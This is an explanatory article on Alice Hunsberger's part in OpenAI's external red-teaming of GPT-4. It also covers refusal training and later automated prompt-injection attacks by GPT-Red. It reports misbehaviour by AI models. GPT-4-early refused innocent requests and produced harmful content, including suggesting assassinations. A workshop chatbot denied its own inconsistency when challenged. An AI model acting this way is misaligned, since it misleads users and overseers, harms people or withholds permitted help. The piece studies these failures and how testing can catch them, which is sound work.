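# Alice Hunsberger and the red-teaming of GPT-4

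## What the documents show about Hunsberger's role

Alice Hunsberger was one of the outside experts OpenAI asked to find out what could go wrong with its language model GPT-4. The company gave them early access before releasing the model in March 2023. Hunsberger works in trust and safety, the part of an online company that writes and enforces rules against abuse and protects users. At the time, she was a vice president at the dating app Grindr.

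OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which reports the model's risks, tests and added safeguards, names Hunsberger among 41 testers thanked at the end. Hunsberger is ninth in the alphabetical list, on page 70. The system card credits the group as a whole with testing the models at early stages and informing both OpenAI's risk assessments and the card itself. It does not list the testers' employers, specialities or individual contributions. It also states that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's deployment plans or policies, so the list is not evidence of whether Hunsberger thought GPT-4 was ready for release.

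OpenAI said it engaged more than 50 experts, but the list omits at least ten of them. OpenAI did not explain the difference.

### Hunsberger's career

Hunsberger started moderating as a hobby. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's short biography, *Alice Hunsberger*, they founded a community forum in 2002 and wrote its first guidelines. On Click to Trust's podcast *Alice Hunsberger on Policy, Operations and Building a Successful Career*, they described it as a message board for punk fans who traded vinyl records. They soon learned that it needed rules and someone to enforce them, and they quit after a few years "because it was awful".

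Hunsberger then earned a film degree and edited documentaries for some years. When that work dried up in the 2009 recession, a friend who had co-founded the dating site OkCupid offered them a way into technology. Hunsberger started there as a part-time frontline moderator, deciding case by case what broke the rules, and stayed for ten years. In PartnerHero's *Introducing Alice Hunsberger*, they recalled also being the site's first customer support hire, then building the support team and managing the trust and safety team. Their last title at OkCupid was Director and Global Head of Customer Experience, according to the Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, the notes to a 2023 podcast episode in which Hunsberger interviewed two OpenAI employees.

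Hunsberger was Vice President of Customer Experience at Grindr, a job that included trust and safety, the part relevant here, along with customer support and user research. Hunsberger ran those teams in the months before Grindr's stock market listing in November 2022, while OpenAI's testing was under way. Hunsberger then moved to PartnerHero, an outsourcing firm that supplies moderators and support staff to other companies, and later to Musubi, which *Through to Thriving* (Navaroli, 2025) described as a firm selling AI content moderation. A conference programme, IQPC's *Alice Goguen Hunsberger*, still listed them at Musubi in March 2026.

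*An Interview with Grindr's Alice Hunsberger* (Sengupta, 2023) gives the clearest picture of the day-to-day work. It took place while Hunsberger was rewriting the app's community guidelines. They had kept a running list of the points where users objected to moderators' decisions or where the moderators themselves were unsure. Hunsberger said that someone selling drugs on the app knows it is against the rules. The harder cases were decent people who reacted badly to something, or who pushed a boundary a little without knowing whether it would get them into trouble. Users report one another, moderators send warnings or impose bans, and banned users appeal. Hunsberger tracked the numbers at each stage. They said appeals often came from people who had not understood the rule or who hoped to change the moderators' minds, and less often resulted from moderators' mistakes.

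Decisions like these are based on a content policy, a company's written rules on which content it allows, with the definitions and edge cases that moderators need to apply them. OpenAI also had a content policy for its models, with categories such as hate speech, advice on self-harm and advice on breaking the law.

### How the testing ran

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's flaws by acting as an attacker or someone misusing it would. With a language model, this mostly means writing a prompt, reading the answer, and trying again with different wording. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) that the practice has quickly become the main way of testing AI models. External red-teaming uses testers from outside the company that builds the model. OpenAI had practised it since launching its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.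 OpenAI acknowledged that it used the term "red teaming" loosely for GPT-4, to include stress tests and boundary tests, which look for edge cases and other ways a model might fail.

GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting testers the same month. It approached researchers and industry professionals in thirteen fields:

- fairness, and alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend)
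- industry trust and safety, and disinformation
- chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity
- economics, law, education, healthcare and human-computer interaction

OpenAI chose the fields based partly on problems seen in earlier models and partly on uses that interested the public. It picked experts for their research or experience in an area of risk, and it acknowledged that this method had biases. The experts did not need to know how to build a model.

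OpenAI very probably included Hunsberger for expertise in "industry trust and safety". This is an inference, since OpenAI did not match names to fields, but no other field on the list fits Hunsberger's career nearly as well. Trust and safety may not have been the field that worried OpenAI most. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the company's own staff, gives natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour as examples of its priorities for GPT-4. Because these are only examples, the omission of trust and safety is weak evidence that it was a lower priority.

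OpenAI gave the testers early versions of GPT-4 that could follow instructions, because the raw model, trained only to predict the next word of internet text, proved too awkward for domain experts to use. One of these versions, which OpenAI called GPT-4-early, had minimal safeguards. The testers also had versions with safeguards still in development, the precursors of GPT-4-launch, OpenAI's name for the model it released to the public.

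Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing a model without safeguards lets the developer see the underlying risk and can reveal dangers nobody had thought of, though some findings will be out of date once the developer adds safeguards. Testers given a model with safeguards can look for holes in those safeguards.

OpenAI ran the exercise in rounds. It started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, had people test them, and adjusted. It tested again as it added each layer of safeguards. Not all testers had to follow a script. Nathan Labenz, a startup founder who tested GPT-4-early, later published the emailed instructions, which urged testers to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products", according to Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*.

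The closest description on record of a trust and safety tester's routine comes from Paul Röttger, co-founder of a company that makes software for detecting toxic content, whom OpenAI approached in the autumn of 2022. *'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023) describes how Röttger asked the model for material such as a terrorist recruitment message, advice on self-harm or a social media biography for a white nationalist, and reported back when it complied. After OpenAI worked on the problem, Röttger tried the same prompt again and got a refusal. Hunsberger may have done something similar, since a dating app's moderators would recognise these harms, but the account is Röttger's and no document shows that it applies to anyone else.

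Ahmad and colleagues describe the general form of such reports. A tester typically submits the prompt and the model's output, assigns the finding to a category, rates the risk (low, medium or high, for instance) and gives reasons for the rating. This description covers OpenAI's practice across several models as of 2024, so the GPT-4 testers may have used a less orderly format.

### From a tester's prompt to the released model

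The expert testers' work influenced GPT-4-launch in two ways. The first was indirect. The risks they identified prompted further research and testing, and their evaluations helped OpenAI decide which automatic tests to build and see which safeguards worked best. The automatic tests gave the model prompts designed to elicit a particular kind of forbidden content and measured how often it appeared, so OpenAI could compare versions of the model without bringing the experts back each time.

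The other route was direct, because prompts that red-teamers had written went into the data OpenAI used to train the model's refusals. Understanding how that training used them requires knowing how OpenAI shaped the model's behaviour in general.

The main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human trainers wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, then adjusted GPT-4 so that its answers earned higher predicted scores. This made the model much safer, but it could still behave badly where OpenAI had given the trainers vague instructions. GPT-4-early was also sometimes too cautious, refusing innocent requests or adding too many caveats.

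So OpenAI added a finer instrument, which it called a rule-based reward model. In plain words, it used a copy of GPT-4 as a marker, with a marking scheme written by people. It worked like this:

1. GPT-4, in training, answers a prompt.
2. The marker receives the answer, usually with the prompt, and a rubric, which is a set of rules in multiple-choice form.
3. The marker picks the option that fits. In OpenAI's simplest example there are four: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (an evasive one, say), an answer with forbidden content, or a safe answer that does not refuse.
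4. The choice becomes part of the reward. If OpenAI knows that the prompt asks for something harmful, refusing earns the reward. If it knows that the prompt is safe, answering earns it, and a needless refusal does not.

The real rubrics were more detailed and resembled content policies. One that OpenAI published has eighteen options, from A to R. To qualify for option A, a refusal must be a bare apology that begins with "I", doesn't contain "we", and doesn't mention laws, safety or policy.

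The marker needed prompts to work on, and the red team supplied some of them. OpenAI took most of the prompts from what people had typed into its products, with their consent, and used its models and human reviewers to sort them into categories of content. It added prompts written by its red-teamers, prompts generated by its models, and prompts from other datasets. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into similar but harmless ones. For instance, a request for a threatening message might become a request for help in replying to one. The marker then checked that GPT-4 did not refuse the harmless version.

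A prompt from Hunsberger could have gone through this process and had some effect on how GPT-4 declined requests or learned not to decline them. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because the company did not publish how many of the prompts came from the red team or who wrote them. The red team was one supplementary source among several.

### Hours, pay and secrecy

The known details of working conditions come from other testers. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team*, for the Financial Times, that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of those the newspaper interviewed received about $100 an hour, which would come to between $1,000 and $4,000 in total, so for people with careers elsewhere it was a side engagement. Hunsberger is not among the fourteen testers the newspaper listed as interviewees, and may have worked more or fewer hours. Hunsberger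 may also not have taken a fee. Sherwood News, which spoke to four people who had tested OpenAI's models, found that some testers decline payment. One GPT-4 tester described the OpenAI staff in charge as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work".

No document shows whether Hunsberger signed a non-disclosure agreement, so it is unclear whether one explains the thin record of their role. OpenAI usually asks its testers to sign such agreements, which cover certain details of the weaknesses they find, and it later wrote the same condition into the terms of its standing pool of testers, the *Red Teaming Network*. Even so, other GPT-4 testers talked to reporters in some detail within weeks of the release. Röttger described individual prompts. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, explained how they had tested the model on chemistry, and Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher,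 described comparing its answers in English and Farsi.

Hunsberger's biography at the Institute for Security and Technology doesn't mention GPT-4. A later biography, Tech Policy Press' *Alice Hunsberger*, lists "AI automation and red teaming" among their experience but doesn't name the model or company. The GPT-4 system card doesn't attribute any finding to them. None of these documents shows which harms Hunsberger tested for, how many hours they spent, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

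## What Hunsberger has said, and what trust and safety experience adds

Hunsberger often speaks about trust and safety and, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, writes a weekly newsletter on it. But there is no known first-hand account by them of testing GPT-4. The closest is the podcast episode they hosted in 2023, while still at Grindr.

One guest was Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, who had earlier built the teams that wrote the community guidelines at Facebook and Airbnb. The other was Todor Markov, an OpenAI researcher who built content moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Integrity Institute, a think tank for trust and safety workers, produced the show. Its summary lists topics including the red-teaming of GPT-4 and the overlap between "platform integrity" and "AI integrity" (integrity is another name for trust and safety). The speakers also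 compared favourite jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. The summary doesn't attribute views to individual speakers, so it doesn't show what Hunsberger thought of the testing.

Sahar Massachi, director of the Integrity Institute, was a guest host on the institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* and gave a personal view afterwards. Massachi concluded that Willner and Markov were doing familiar work: weighing trade-offs, checking quality and planning for users who try to get round the rules. Some of it was very practical, such as keeping penises out of DALL-E's pictures on launch day. Massachi also counted alignment research as integrity work.

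Hunsberger later took a similar position in All Tech Is Human's *Alice Hunsberger profile interview*, which is undated but comes from their time at Musubi. They said tech companies had long separated trust and safety teams, which enforced policy against bad actors, from "responsible AI" teams, which looked after the fairness and transparency of the technology. Hunsberger argued that the two functions "must be one and the same", because trust and safety teams now run the AI systems that moderate users, build guardrails for generative AI products and deal with the harm people do using AI.

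This is a good argument for putting the two teams together. It supports less strongly the idea that trust and safety people make better red-teamers, since two jobs can overlap without people from one being especially good at the other. Hunsberger also has an interest in the matter because her employer sells AI tools to trust and safety teams.

In the same interview, Hunsberger said that companies often treat trust and safety as a cost centre and underfund its long-term work. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, which fits the complaint. Hunsberger was more hopeful at TrustCon, the profession's conference, in the summer of 2025. In the recording, Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Live at TrustCon 2025* (2025), they said the business case was "still open". X had cut its teams and kept its users, but the head of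 Pinterest now talked about safety a great deal, which Hunsberger said chief executives rarely did a few years earlier. They said some of this might be a PR stunt.

### Guardrails and their costs

The TrustCon recording also has Hunsberger's fullest public discussion of how a chatbot should behave. They had brought two news stories. One was about people with body dysmorphia, a disorder in which someone fixates on supposed flaws in their appearance, asking chatbots to rate their looks brutally. The other was about a new company offering AI therapy.

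Hunsberger compared the problem to their 13 years at dating apps, where users expected strong protection but the company couldn't control what people did when they met. Hunsberger had asked AI for ways to calm their son after an hour-long meltdown, and for balanced meals with calorie counts, and found it very useful. But their professional instinct was to tell people not to use AI for therapy or calorie counting, because some would be harmed. A chatbot strict enough to protect those people would also frustrate someone who just wanted a healthier breakfast. Hunsberger said, "I don't know how to reconcile it."

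Trust and safety people call this kind of conflict the Trust and Safety Triangle, the pull between privacy, safety and self-expression (Kowert, 2025). In *The Safety Triforce*, Kowert recommends a podcast interview with Hunsberger as an overview. Hunsberger discussed the same conflict while at PartnerHero, in Humanity @Work's *How to Keep Online Platforms Safe for Everyone*.

Hunsberger also said at TrustCon that trust and safety teams are how companies "put their values into action". The example was Grok, the chatbot built into X, which had reportedly been checking Elon Musk's posts before answering. If X wants to spread Musk's worldview, Hunsberger said, it is hard to say whether this is a feature, a bug or both. Red-teamers have the same difficulty. They can show that a model slants its answers, but whether the slant counts as a defect depends on what the company wants, and outside testers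 may disagree with the company.

In July 2025, Hunsberger told Navaroli that a company adopting "hateful, bigoted policies" should at least measure the impact and own up to it.

### Two examples from the system card

Two examples in OpenAI's system card show how a moderator's experience might be useful. OpenAI did not credit either to Hunsberger.

In the first, OpenAI pointed out that the same threatening sentence can be unacceptable from a children's chatbot and fine in a work of fiction. One such sentence might be "I know where you live, and you won't see me coming." A simple rule against any statement of intent to hurt someone would protect the children, but it would also rule out most crime novels.

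So a policy writer adds an exception for fiction, and then has to think about how people will abuse it. A man who wants to frighten his former girlfriend can ask for a scene in which a character leaves a threatening voicemail, and then send her the text. The policy writer might narrow the exception to exclude requests that include a real person's name, address or workplace. But novelists set books in real streets, so the narrower exception has edge cases too, and somebody has to decide them in a way that others can apply consistently.

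Moderators and policy writers do this kind of drafting for a living, and OpenAI needed it for the rubrics it used to train GPT-4's refusals. But if nothing in the conversation shows that the user is a child, no definition of a threat will help, and the company that builds the children's chatbot has to set a stricter rule for the whole product.

The second example is about moderation filters, or classifiers, which score each text for how likely it is to break a rule. The company chooses the score above which it blocks a text. OpenAI warned that a filter may flag a harmless love story because its characters are queer. This can happen if, for instance, most mentions of gay people in the filter's training texts are in pornography or abuse, so the filter learns to give higher scores to texts containing the word "gay".

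A made-up example shows how easy this is to miss. Suppose people write 10,000 love stories and 100 of them break the rules. The filter catches 90 of those, but it also wrongly blocks 198 of the 9,900 harmless stories. A busy team might accept that 2% error rate. Now suppose that 1,000 of the harmless stories have queer characters, and that 100 of the wrongly blocked stories are among them. The error rate for harmless queer love stories is then 10%, about nine times the rate of roughly 1.1% for the other harmless stories, even though the overall rate is still 2%.

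The team could lower the blocking score to catch the ten bad stories it missed, but it would then block more harmless ones, and if the bias stayed the same, a disproportionate share of those would be queer stories. The team can't work out from statistics how many wrongly blocked stories one missed bad story is worth. The Integrity Institute's *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work* makes this point about hate speech, where people who tune a filter are deciding, usually without admitting it, what a community can tolerate.

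Hunsberger has spoken about what people lose when they can't find such material, though the subject was online communities, not filters. They told the TrustCon audience that as a lonely teenager in the American South, working out their sexuality, they found people on the internet who understood them.

Appeals reveal some of a platform's wrongful blocks, and Hunsberger tracked appeals at Grindr. But when a chatbot refuses to write a story, the user will often just rephrase the request or give up. So a red-teamer has to look for the error, for example by asking for the same love story twice, once about a man and a woman and once about two men, and comparing the answers. An attacker's mindset doesn't help much here, because the user has done nothing wrong. Experience with wrongly punished users probably helps more.

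Habits from moderation can also mislead a tester. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* argues that moderation reduces every item to one question, whether to permit it, while a chatbot writes its answer on the spot and its makers have to ask what it should say. Ravi Iyer, who studies the design of online platforms, made the related point in a discussion published by Lawfare that it is both illegitimate and impossible to write rules that decide everything.

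The objection is partly right. If a user with an eating disorder asks for a very low-calorie meal plan, training helps a moderator spot the danger. But a flat refusal may be a poor reply, and a clinician would know better what to write instead. OpenAI's rubrics went a little beyond yes or no by distinguishing good refusals from bad ones.

### A test by practitioners

The best direct evidence on what trust and safety people find when they test chatbots comes from a workshop at TrustCon 2025. Weedon, Skeadas and Amos ran the workshop for Columbia University's Technology & Democracy Initiative and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public red-teaming. They described it in *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (2025), which does not mention Hunsberger.

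The participants were trust and safety practitioners, civil society advocates, academics and regulators. The organisers taught them to think through what could go wrong with a system before it does, and gave them attack techniques and sample prompts. The participants then made up their own scenarios and tried them on several language models playing two roles, a virtual therapist and a history tutor called "Ask the Historian".

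The models consistently refused blunt requests, such as one for detailed instructions for violence. They did worse when the danger lay in the context:

- A participant playing someone with depression asked for the tallest buildings in New York City, and the chatbot listed them.
- Participants playing lonely adults who wanted to connect with children got advice that could serve for grooming, which means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them.
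- One model wrongly called endorphins dangerous, yet gave detailed meal plans of under 1,000 calories a day.
- When participants switched from English to Spanish, models that had kept to appropriate limits began offering explicit advice on infidelity, which nobody had asked for. Challenged about the inconsistency, the model denied it.
- The history tutor accepted a false claim that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders and repeated it later in the conversation.

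Trust and safety moderators have dealt with several of these problems for many years, including grooming, suicide risk and eating disorders. They know that a worrying message often looks harmless by itself. This experience quite plausibly led participants to try the prompts they did.

The workshop can't confirm it, however. The organisers had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether programmers or schoolteachers would have found the same faults as quickly. They had also just trained the participants, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of the training. They published no count of attempts or failures and did not name the models.

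One clear example from a workshop like this is enough to show that a failure is possible, but not to show how common it is. The organisers' conclusion that AI tools "simply cannot grasp nuance" goes well beyond what they observed in one session with a few models in 2025.

A proper test of the claim would give two groups, one with trust and safety experience and one without, the same model and the same number of hours, and have judges rate the findings without knowing which group produced them. None of the work discussed here includes such a test. Even Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), drawing on Microsoft's experience in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, wrote that many questions about how to conduct red-teaming remained open.

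### What happened to content moderation

Gillespie and colleagues, researchers at Microsoft, argue that red-teaming is repeating the early years of content moderation and could repeat its mistakes.

Red-teamers look for much the same things as moderators, including hate speech, harassment, self-harm and child abuse, and their employers also decide privately what counts as harmful. Many social media companies first asked their own engineers and other staff to judge content. These people did not resemble the users, and the companies often underestimated the harm to women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* adds that early moderation systems that ignored cultural context removed both too much and too little.

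This history supports bringing in people like Hunsberger, who had spent years at a dating app for LGBTQ users. It also shows that experience in the industry is not enough, since the industry itself made these mistakes. A moderator who has worked only in English may do no better than an engineer at noticing that a safeguard fails in Spanish.

The essay also discusses the labour behind red-teaming, which companies get from salaried staff, outside experts, volunteers and low-paid contract workers. Each arrangement affects what people can report. Employees have job security but may not be free to refuse the work or to speak publicly about what they find. Anthropic once had several hundred untrained crowdworkers provoke its chatbot and judge whether the answers were harmful. Work that companies send out piecemeal around the world is harder to trace, and the people doing it are harder to protect.

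The essay is less reliable on GPT-4. Gillespie and colleagues write that OpenAI's outside experts came "primarily" from trust and safety and cybersecurity, but OpenAI never published how many came from each of its thirteen fields. They also write that companies compensate such experts with prestige, job opportunities and free use of their models instead of money, but most of the GPT-4 testers whom the Financial Times interviewed received a fee.

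They acknowledge that their essay does not rest on a particular empirical study. Such an essay can identify risks that a company should look into, and the parallels with moderation are close enough to take seriously. But it can't show that red-teaming will go the same way, or that people with moderation experience would prevent that.

Their last concern is psychological harm, which companies overlooked for years among moderators. Hunsberger, speaking to Navaroli about trust and safety in general, warned newcomers that "it's impossible to do the work and not be impacted", and called it both rewarding and traumatising. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that red-teamers have unmet mental health needs, which employers should treat as a workplace safety issue. It compares red-teamers with content moderators, actors, therapists and conflict photographers, and looks at how those professions protect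 their people.

The comparison with actors is useful because, while a moderator reads abuse written by others, a red-teamer has to invent the abusive request, stay in character and push for a worse answer. The GPT-4 testers did this only part-time, so their exposure was far smaller than a full-time moderator's.

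## What the exercise caught and what it missed

People who deliberately probed GPT-4-early could get it to produce five kinds of harmful content, OpenAI reported:

- advice on self-harm, or encouragement to do it
- graphic erotic or violent material
- harassing, demeaning and hateful text
- material useful for planning attacks or other violence
- instructions for finding illegal content

OpenAI printed some of GPT-4-early's answers next to GPT-4-launch's answers to the same prompts. Sherwood News picked out several of the worst early answers, including step-by-step instructions for laundering money, jokes mocking Muslims and disabled people, and letters threatening someone with gang rape. Labenz told Sherwood that GPT-4-early had once suggested assassinating leaders in AI, naming them and giving reasons. OpenAI warned that it had hand-picked its examples, so they show what the model could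 do but not how often.

Smaller models had most of these weaknesses too. But OpenAI found that GPT-4-early posed more risk than its predecessors in finding websites that sell illegal goods and in planning attacks. It also wrote more coherently, which could make false or manipulative text more persuasive. People might also combine it with outside data to identify private individuals, which is a danger for anyone who goes by a first name on a dating app.

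### The measured change

OpenAI published three figures comparing the released GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the previous generation:

- GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often. If GPT-3.5 had answered 50 out of 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have answered 9.
- It handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often. If GPT-3.5 had handled 60 out of 100 properly, GPT-4 would have handled about 77.
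- On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The starting points of 50 and 60 are made up to show what the percentages mean. The improvements are large, but nobody can work out from them how much the red team contributed.

OpenAI compared the released model with GPT-3.5, not with GPT-4-early. Some of the change may have come from GPT-4 being a different and more capable model even before anyone added safeguards. But where GPT-4-early was more dangerous than GPT-3.5, as with planning attacks, the safeguards had more to undo than the figures suggest.

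The figures also reflect the combined effect of everything OpenAI did, including its use of the red team's prompts. OpenAI removed erotic text from the training data, trained the model on human rankings, added the rule-based rewards, and collected further rankings from people trying to get round the safeguards.

OpenAI could have measured the effect of the testers' prompts by training a second copy of GPT-4 in the same way but without them, then trying both copies on harmful requests that neither had seen. Leaving out only the prompts from trust and safety testers would have measured that group's effect. Even this would probably underestimate it, because if a tester's report led OpenAI to write a new rubric, the second copy would still benefit from the rubric. The system card contains no such comparison.

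OpenAI's automatic tests were also narrow. They focused on the kinds of content OpenAI considered high-risk or was already working to reduce, so a model could do well on them and still fail elsewhere. OpenAI concentrated on content that could do harm in any context, which probably leaves out failures like the one at the 2025 TrustCon workshop, where a chatbot listed tall buildings for a user who had presented as depressed.

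### Limits that OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI was fairly frank about the exercise's weaknesses. Its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and its selection favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how the testers interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding testers favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

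Inviting Hunsberger helped with at most one of these problems. Hunsberger came from outside universities and AI companies, but had spent their trust and safety career at American dating apps, so including them did not make the group less Western.

The safeguards had the same slant. OpenAI designed, built and tested them mostly in English and from an American point of view. It had some evidence that they carried over to other languages but hadn't tested this thoroughly. It expected mistakes, such as a filter marking text as hateful when people in another culture would find it harmless.

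OpenAI later recruited more widely for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could hold spoken conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers took part, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages between them. That range makes it more likely that someone will notice if a safeguard fails in Farsi, for example, although some of the languages may have had only one tester.

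Other problems remained in the released GPT-4. OpenAI published jailbreaks that still got GPT-4-launch to write racist and misogynistic text. Training on people's attempts to get round the safeguards had made the model more robust but hadn't solved the problem. In a passage added after the release, OpenAI thanked Shane Jones, a software engineer who was not on its list of testers, for being the first to publicly report a way to make GPT-4 create images it would otherwise refuse. The testers could hardly have found this method, because GPT-4 couldn't yet create images when they tested it.

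Both versions also repeated social biases. Refusal training does little to reduce them because they can appear in responses to innocent requests. For example, a model asked for a story set in a hospital can make all the doctors men.

### What other testers said

Several other testers spoke publicly about what the exercise could not reach. There is no record of whether Hunsberger shares their views.

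Röttger told Smith that it was very hard to predict how people would use these models. Developers were getting better at reducing the risks they knew about, but Röttger expected unknown ones to emerge as more people used the technology. Röttger also worried about content that is "awful but lawful". It is easy to decide that a model shouldn't recruit for terrorists. With nasty but legal material, private companies decide what a model may produce, and Röttger noted that outside auditors and governments have little oversight of those decisions.

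Heather Frase, who worked at CSET, the technology policy centre at Georgetown University, tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals. According to CSET's summary of Frase's view, the risks would grow with widespread use because "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment".

Suppose a dangerous answer turns up once in every 100,000 conversations, in a situation nobody thought to test. Fifty testers holding 200 conversations each would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. A product with a million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. This calculation applies only to harms nobody anticipated, because skilled testers do much better than chance on harms they are looking for.

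Frase wanted a public register of incidents involving language models, like those that exist for cyberattacks and consumer fraud. OpenAI used standard trust and safety methods to watch for misuse after the release. Automatic filters and human reviewers looked for violations, and OpenAI warned, suspended or banned people who kept breaking the rules. This monitoring informs OpenAI, but a public register would also inform other developers and the people trying to protect users elsewhere.

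Aviv Ovadya, then a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected that testing a model does not prepare the institutions it will affect. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, Ovadya proposed "violet teaming", or using the technology itself to defend public institutions and shared goods such as trust. Developers would give people building protective tools access to a model, as far as possible before releasing it to everyone.

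A dating app is a good example, though not one Ovadya used. Even if GPT-4 refuses to write romance scams, scammers can use another model, and the app still has to deal with more convincing fake profiles. With early access, the app's trust and safety team could prepare a filter before those profiles arrived.

Ovadya also wanted assemblies of randomly chosen members of the public, paid for their time, to help decide a model's limits. Facebook had run small pilots of such assemblies on climate misinformation in five countries.

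Labenz was more worried about where the technology was heading than about the GPT-4 test. Labenz had got access to GPT-4-early through a customer preview programme at Waymark, a company that makes video adverts from text, and found it far better than anything the public had seen. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2023, Labenz doubted that control measures were anywhere near good enough for OpenAI's stated goal of building AI that outperforms people at basically everything. Labenz was relaxed about the missing safeguards in GPT-4-early, telling Sherwood News that it was like a car without seat belts that nobody was driving on the road, but expected a truly independent organisation to take over the testing eventually.

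Labenz withheld part of the story for a long time because telling it would have felt like an attack on OpenAI. Other testers may have kept quiet for similar reasons, so the small number of public complaints is weak evidence that testers were satisfied, and Hunsberger's silence isn't evidence either way.

Most of the testers who spoke to Sherwood thought that OpenAI took safety seriously, listened to them and made changes to address the problems they found. Röttger saw a prompt refused on the second try, which fits this account. But Sherwood spoke to only four testers, at least one of whom had worked on GPT-4o. It also interviewed the head of a company that OpenAI paid for red-teaming. Even if the testers were right, OpenAI could fix only the problems they had found, and Röttger, Frase and Ovadya were talking about harms that appear later or somewhere else.

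### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether red-teaming was "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They studied the research literature and six exercises, including the one for GPT-4, and found no agreement on what red-teaming covers, how to run it or what to publish afterwards.

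The organisers published specific examples of harmful output for only three of the six exercises. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises, while OpenAI published a selection for GPT-4. Feffer and colleagues also found that testers with little time kept returning to whatever was easiest to provoke. This criticism applies less to GPT-4, since expert testers generally worked with fewer restrictions and explored risks in more detail.

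"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" reaches a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It argues that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry regulators have about AI verges on security theater. The paper relies only on what companies have disclosed, and it accepts that the red-teaming they do in private may work well.

They also drew up a list of questions for anyone organising such an exercise, and OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4 testing covers some of them. OpenAI described the versions it tested, the testers' fields and the likely biases in its selection. It did not publish what would count as success, how much risk it would accept, how many problems the testers found or what happened to each one. Without this information, an outsider can't tell how thorough the exercise was.

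OpenAI's own staff made the case for external red-teaming later that year. Ahmad and colleagues claimed four benefits:

- It uncovers new risks. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when nobody had intended it to.
- It finds holes in safeguards. Testers of DALL-E found a class of prompts that got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.
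- It brings in specialist knowledge. Scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.
- It adds independent judgement, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

The voice and DALL-E examples are good evidence that red-teaming can have practical value, because testers found faults that OpenAI could act on. The claim that the testing was independent is much weaker, at least for GPT-4. OpenAI chose the testers, paid at least some of them, set the terms of their access and decided what to publish.

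OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a summary published with the paper, gives three limits of red-teaming. Findings go out of date as models change. Describing a successful attack can help people misuse a model. As models become more capable, testers need to know more to judge the models' answers.

The risk of helping attackers is a fair reason to withhold some prompts, but it hardly explains withholding a count of the problems found. The need for ever more knowledge probably matters more in chemistry than in trust and safety, because a moderator can recognise a threat however clever its author is, although subtle manipulation may become harder to spot. OpenAI also said it needed to do more to include the public's views on how models should behave, which is close to what Ovadya had asked for.

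### Testing in 2026

OpenAI has since automated part of the work. *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that human red-teaming takes a lot of time and can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. This means planting instructions in something an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the system do what the attacker wants.

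In training, GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defending models earn one when they resist the attack and still finish their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026.

GPT-Red found a successful attack on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The main version of GPT-5.6, which had trained against GPT-Red, failed on 0.05% of one broad type of its attacks. A different attacker might do better. But on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best released model from four months earlier.

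This addresses two of the weaknesses of 2023, fragile safeguards and the limited hours people can spend attacking them. But it does so mostly for prompt injection, and many of the GPT-4 testers' findings were about users who themselves asked for something harmful. GPT-Red also needs a person to define exactly what counts as a successful attack. It is much harder to check whether a short story is really a threat to somebody's former girlfriend than whether a system sent a private file to a stranger, which is easy.

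GPT-Red does not solve the problem of who chooses the risks either. OpenAI did not describe a role for trust and safety practitioners in running it. The company said it would continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red, so practitioners could still take part in that work.

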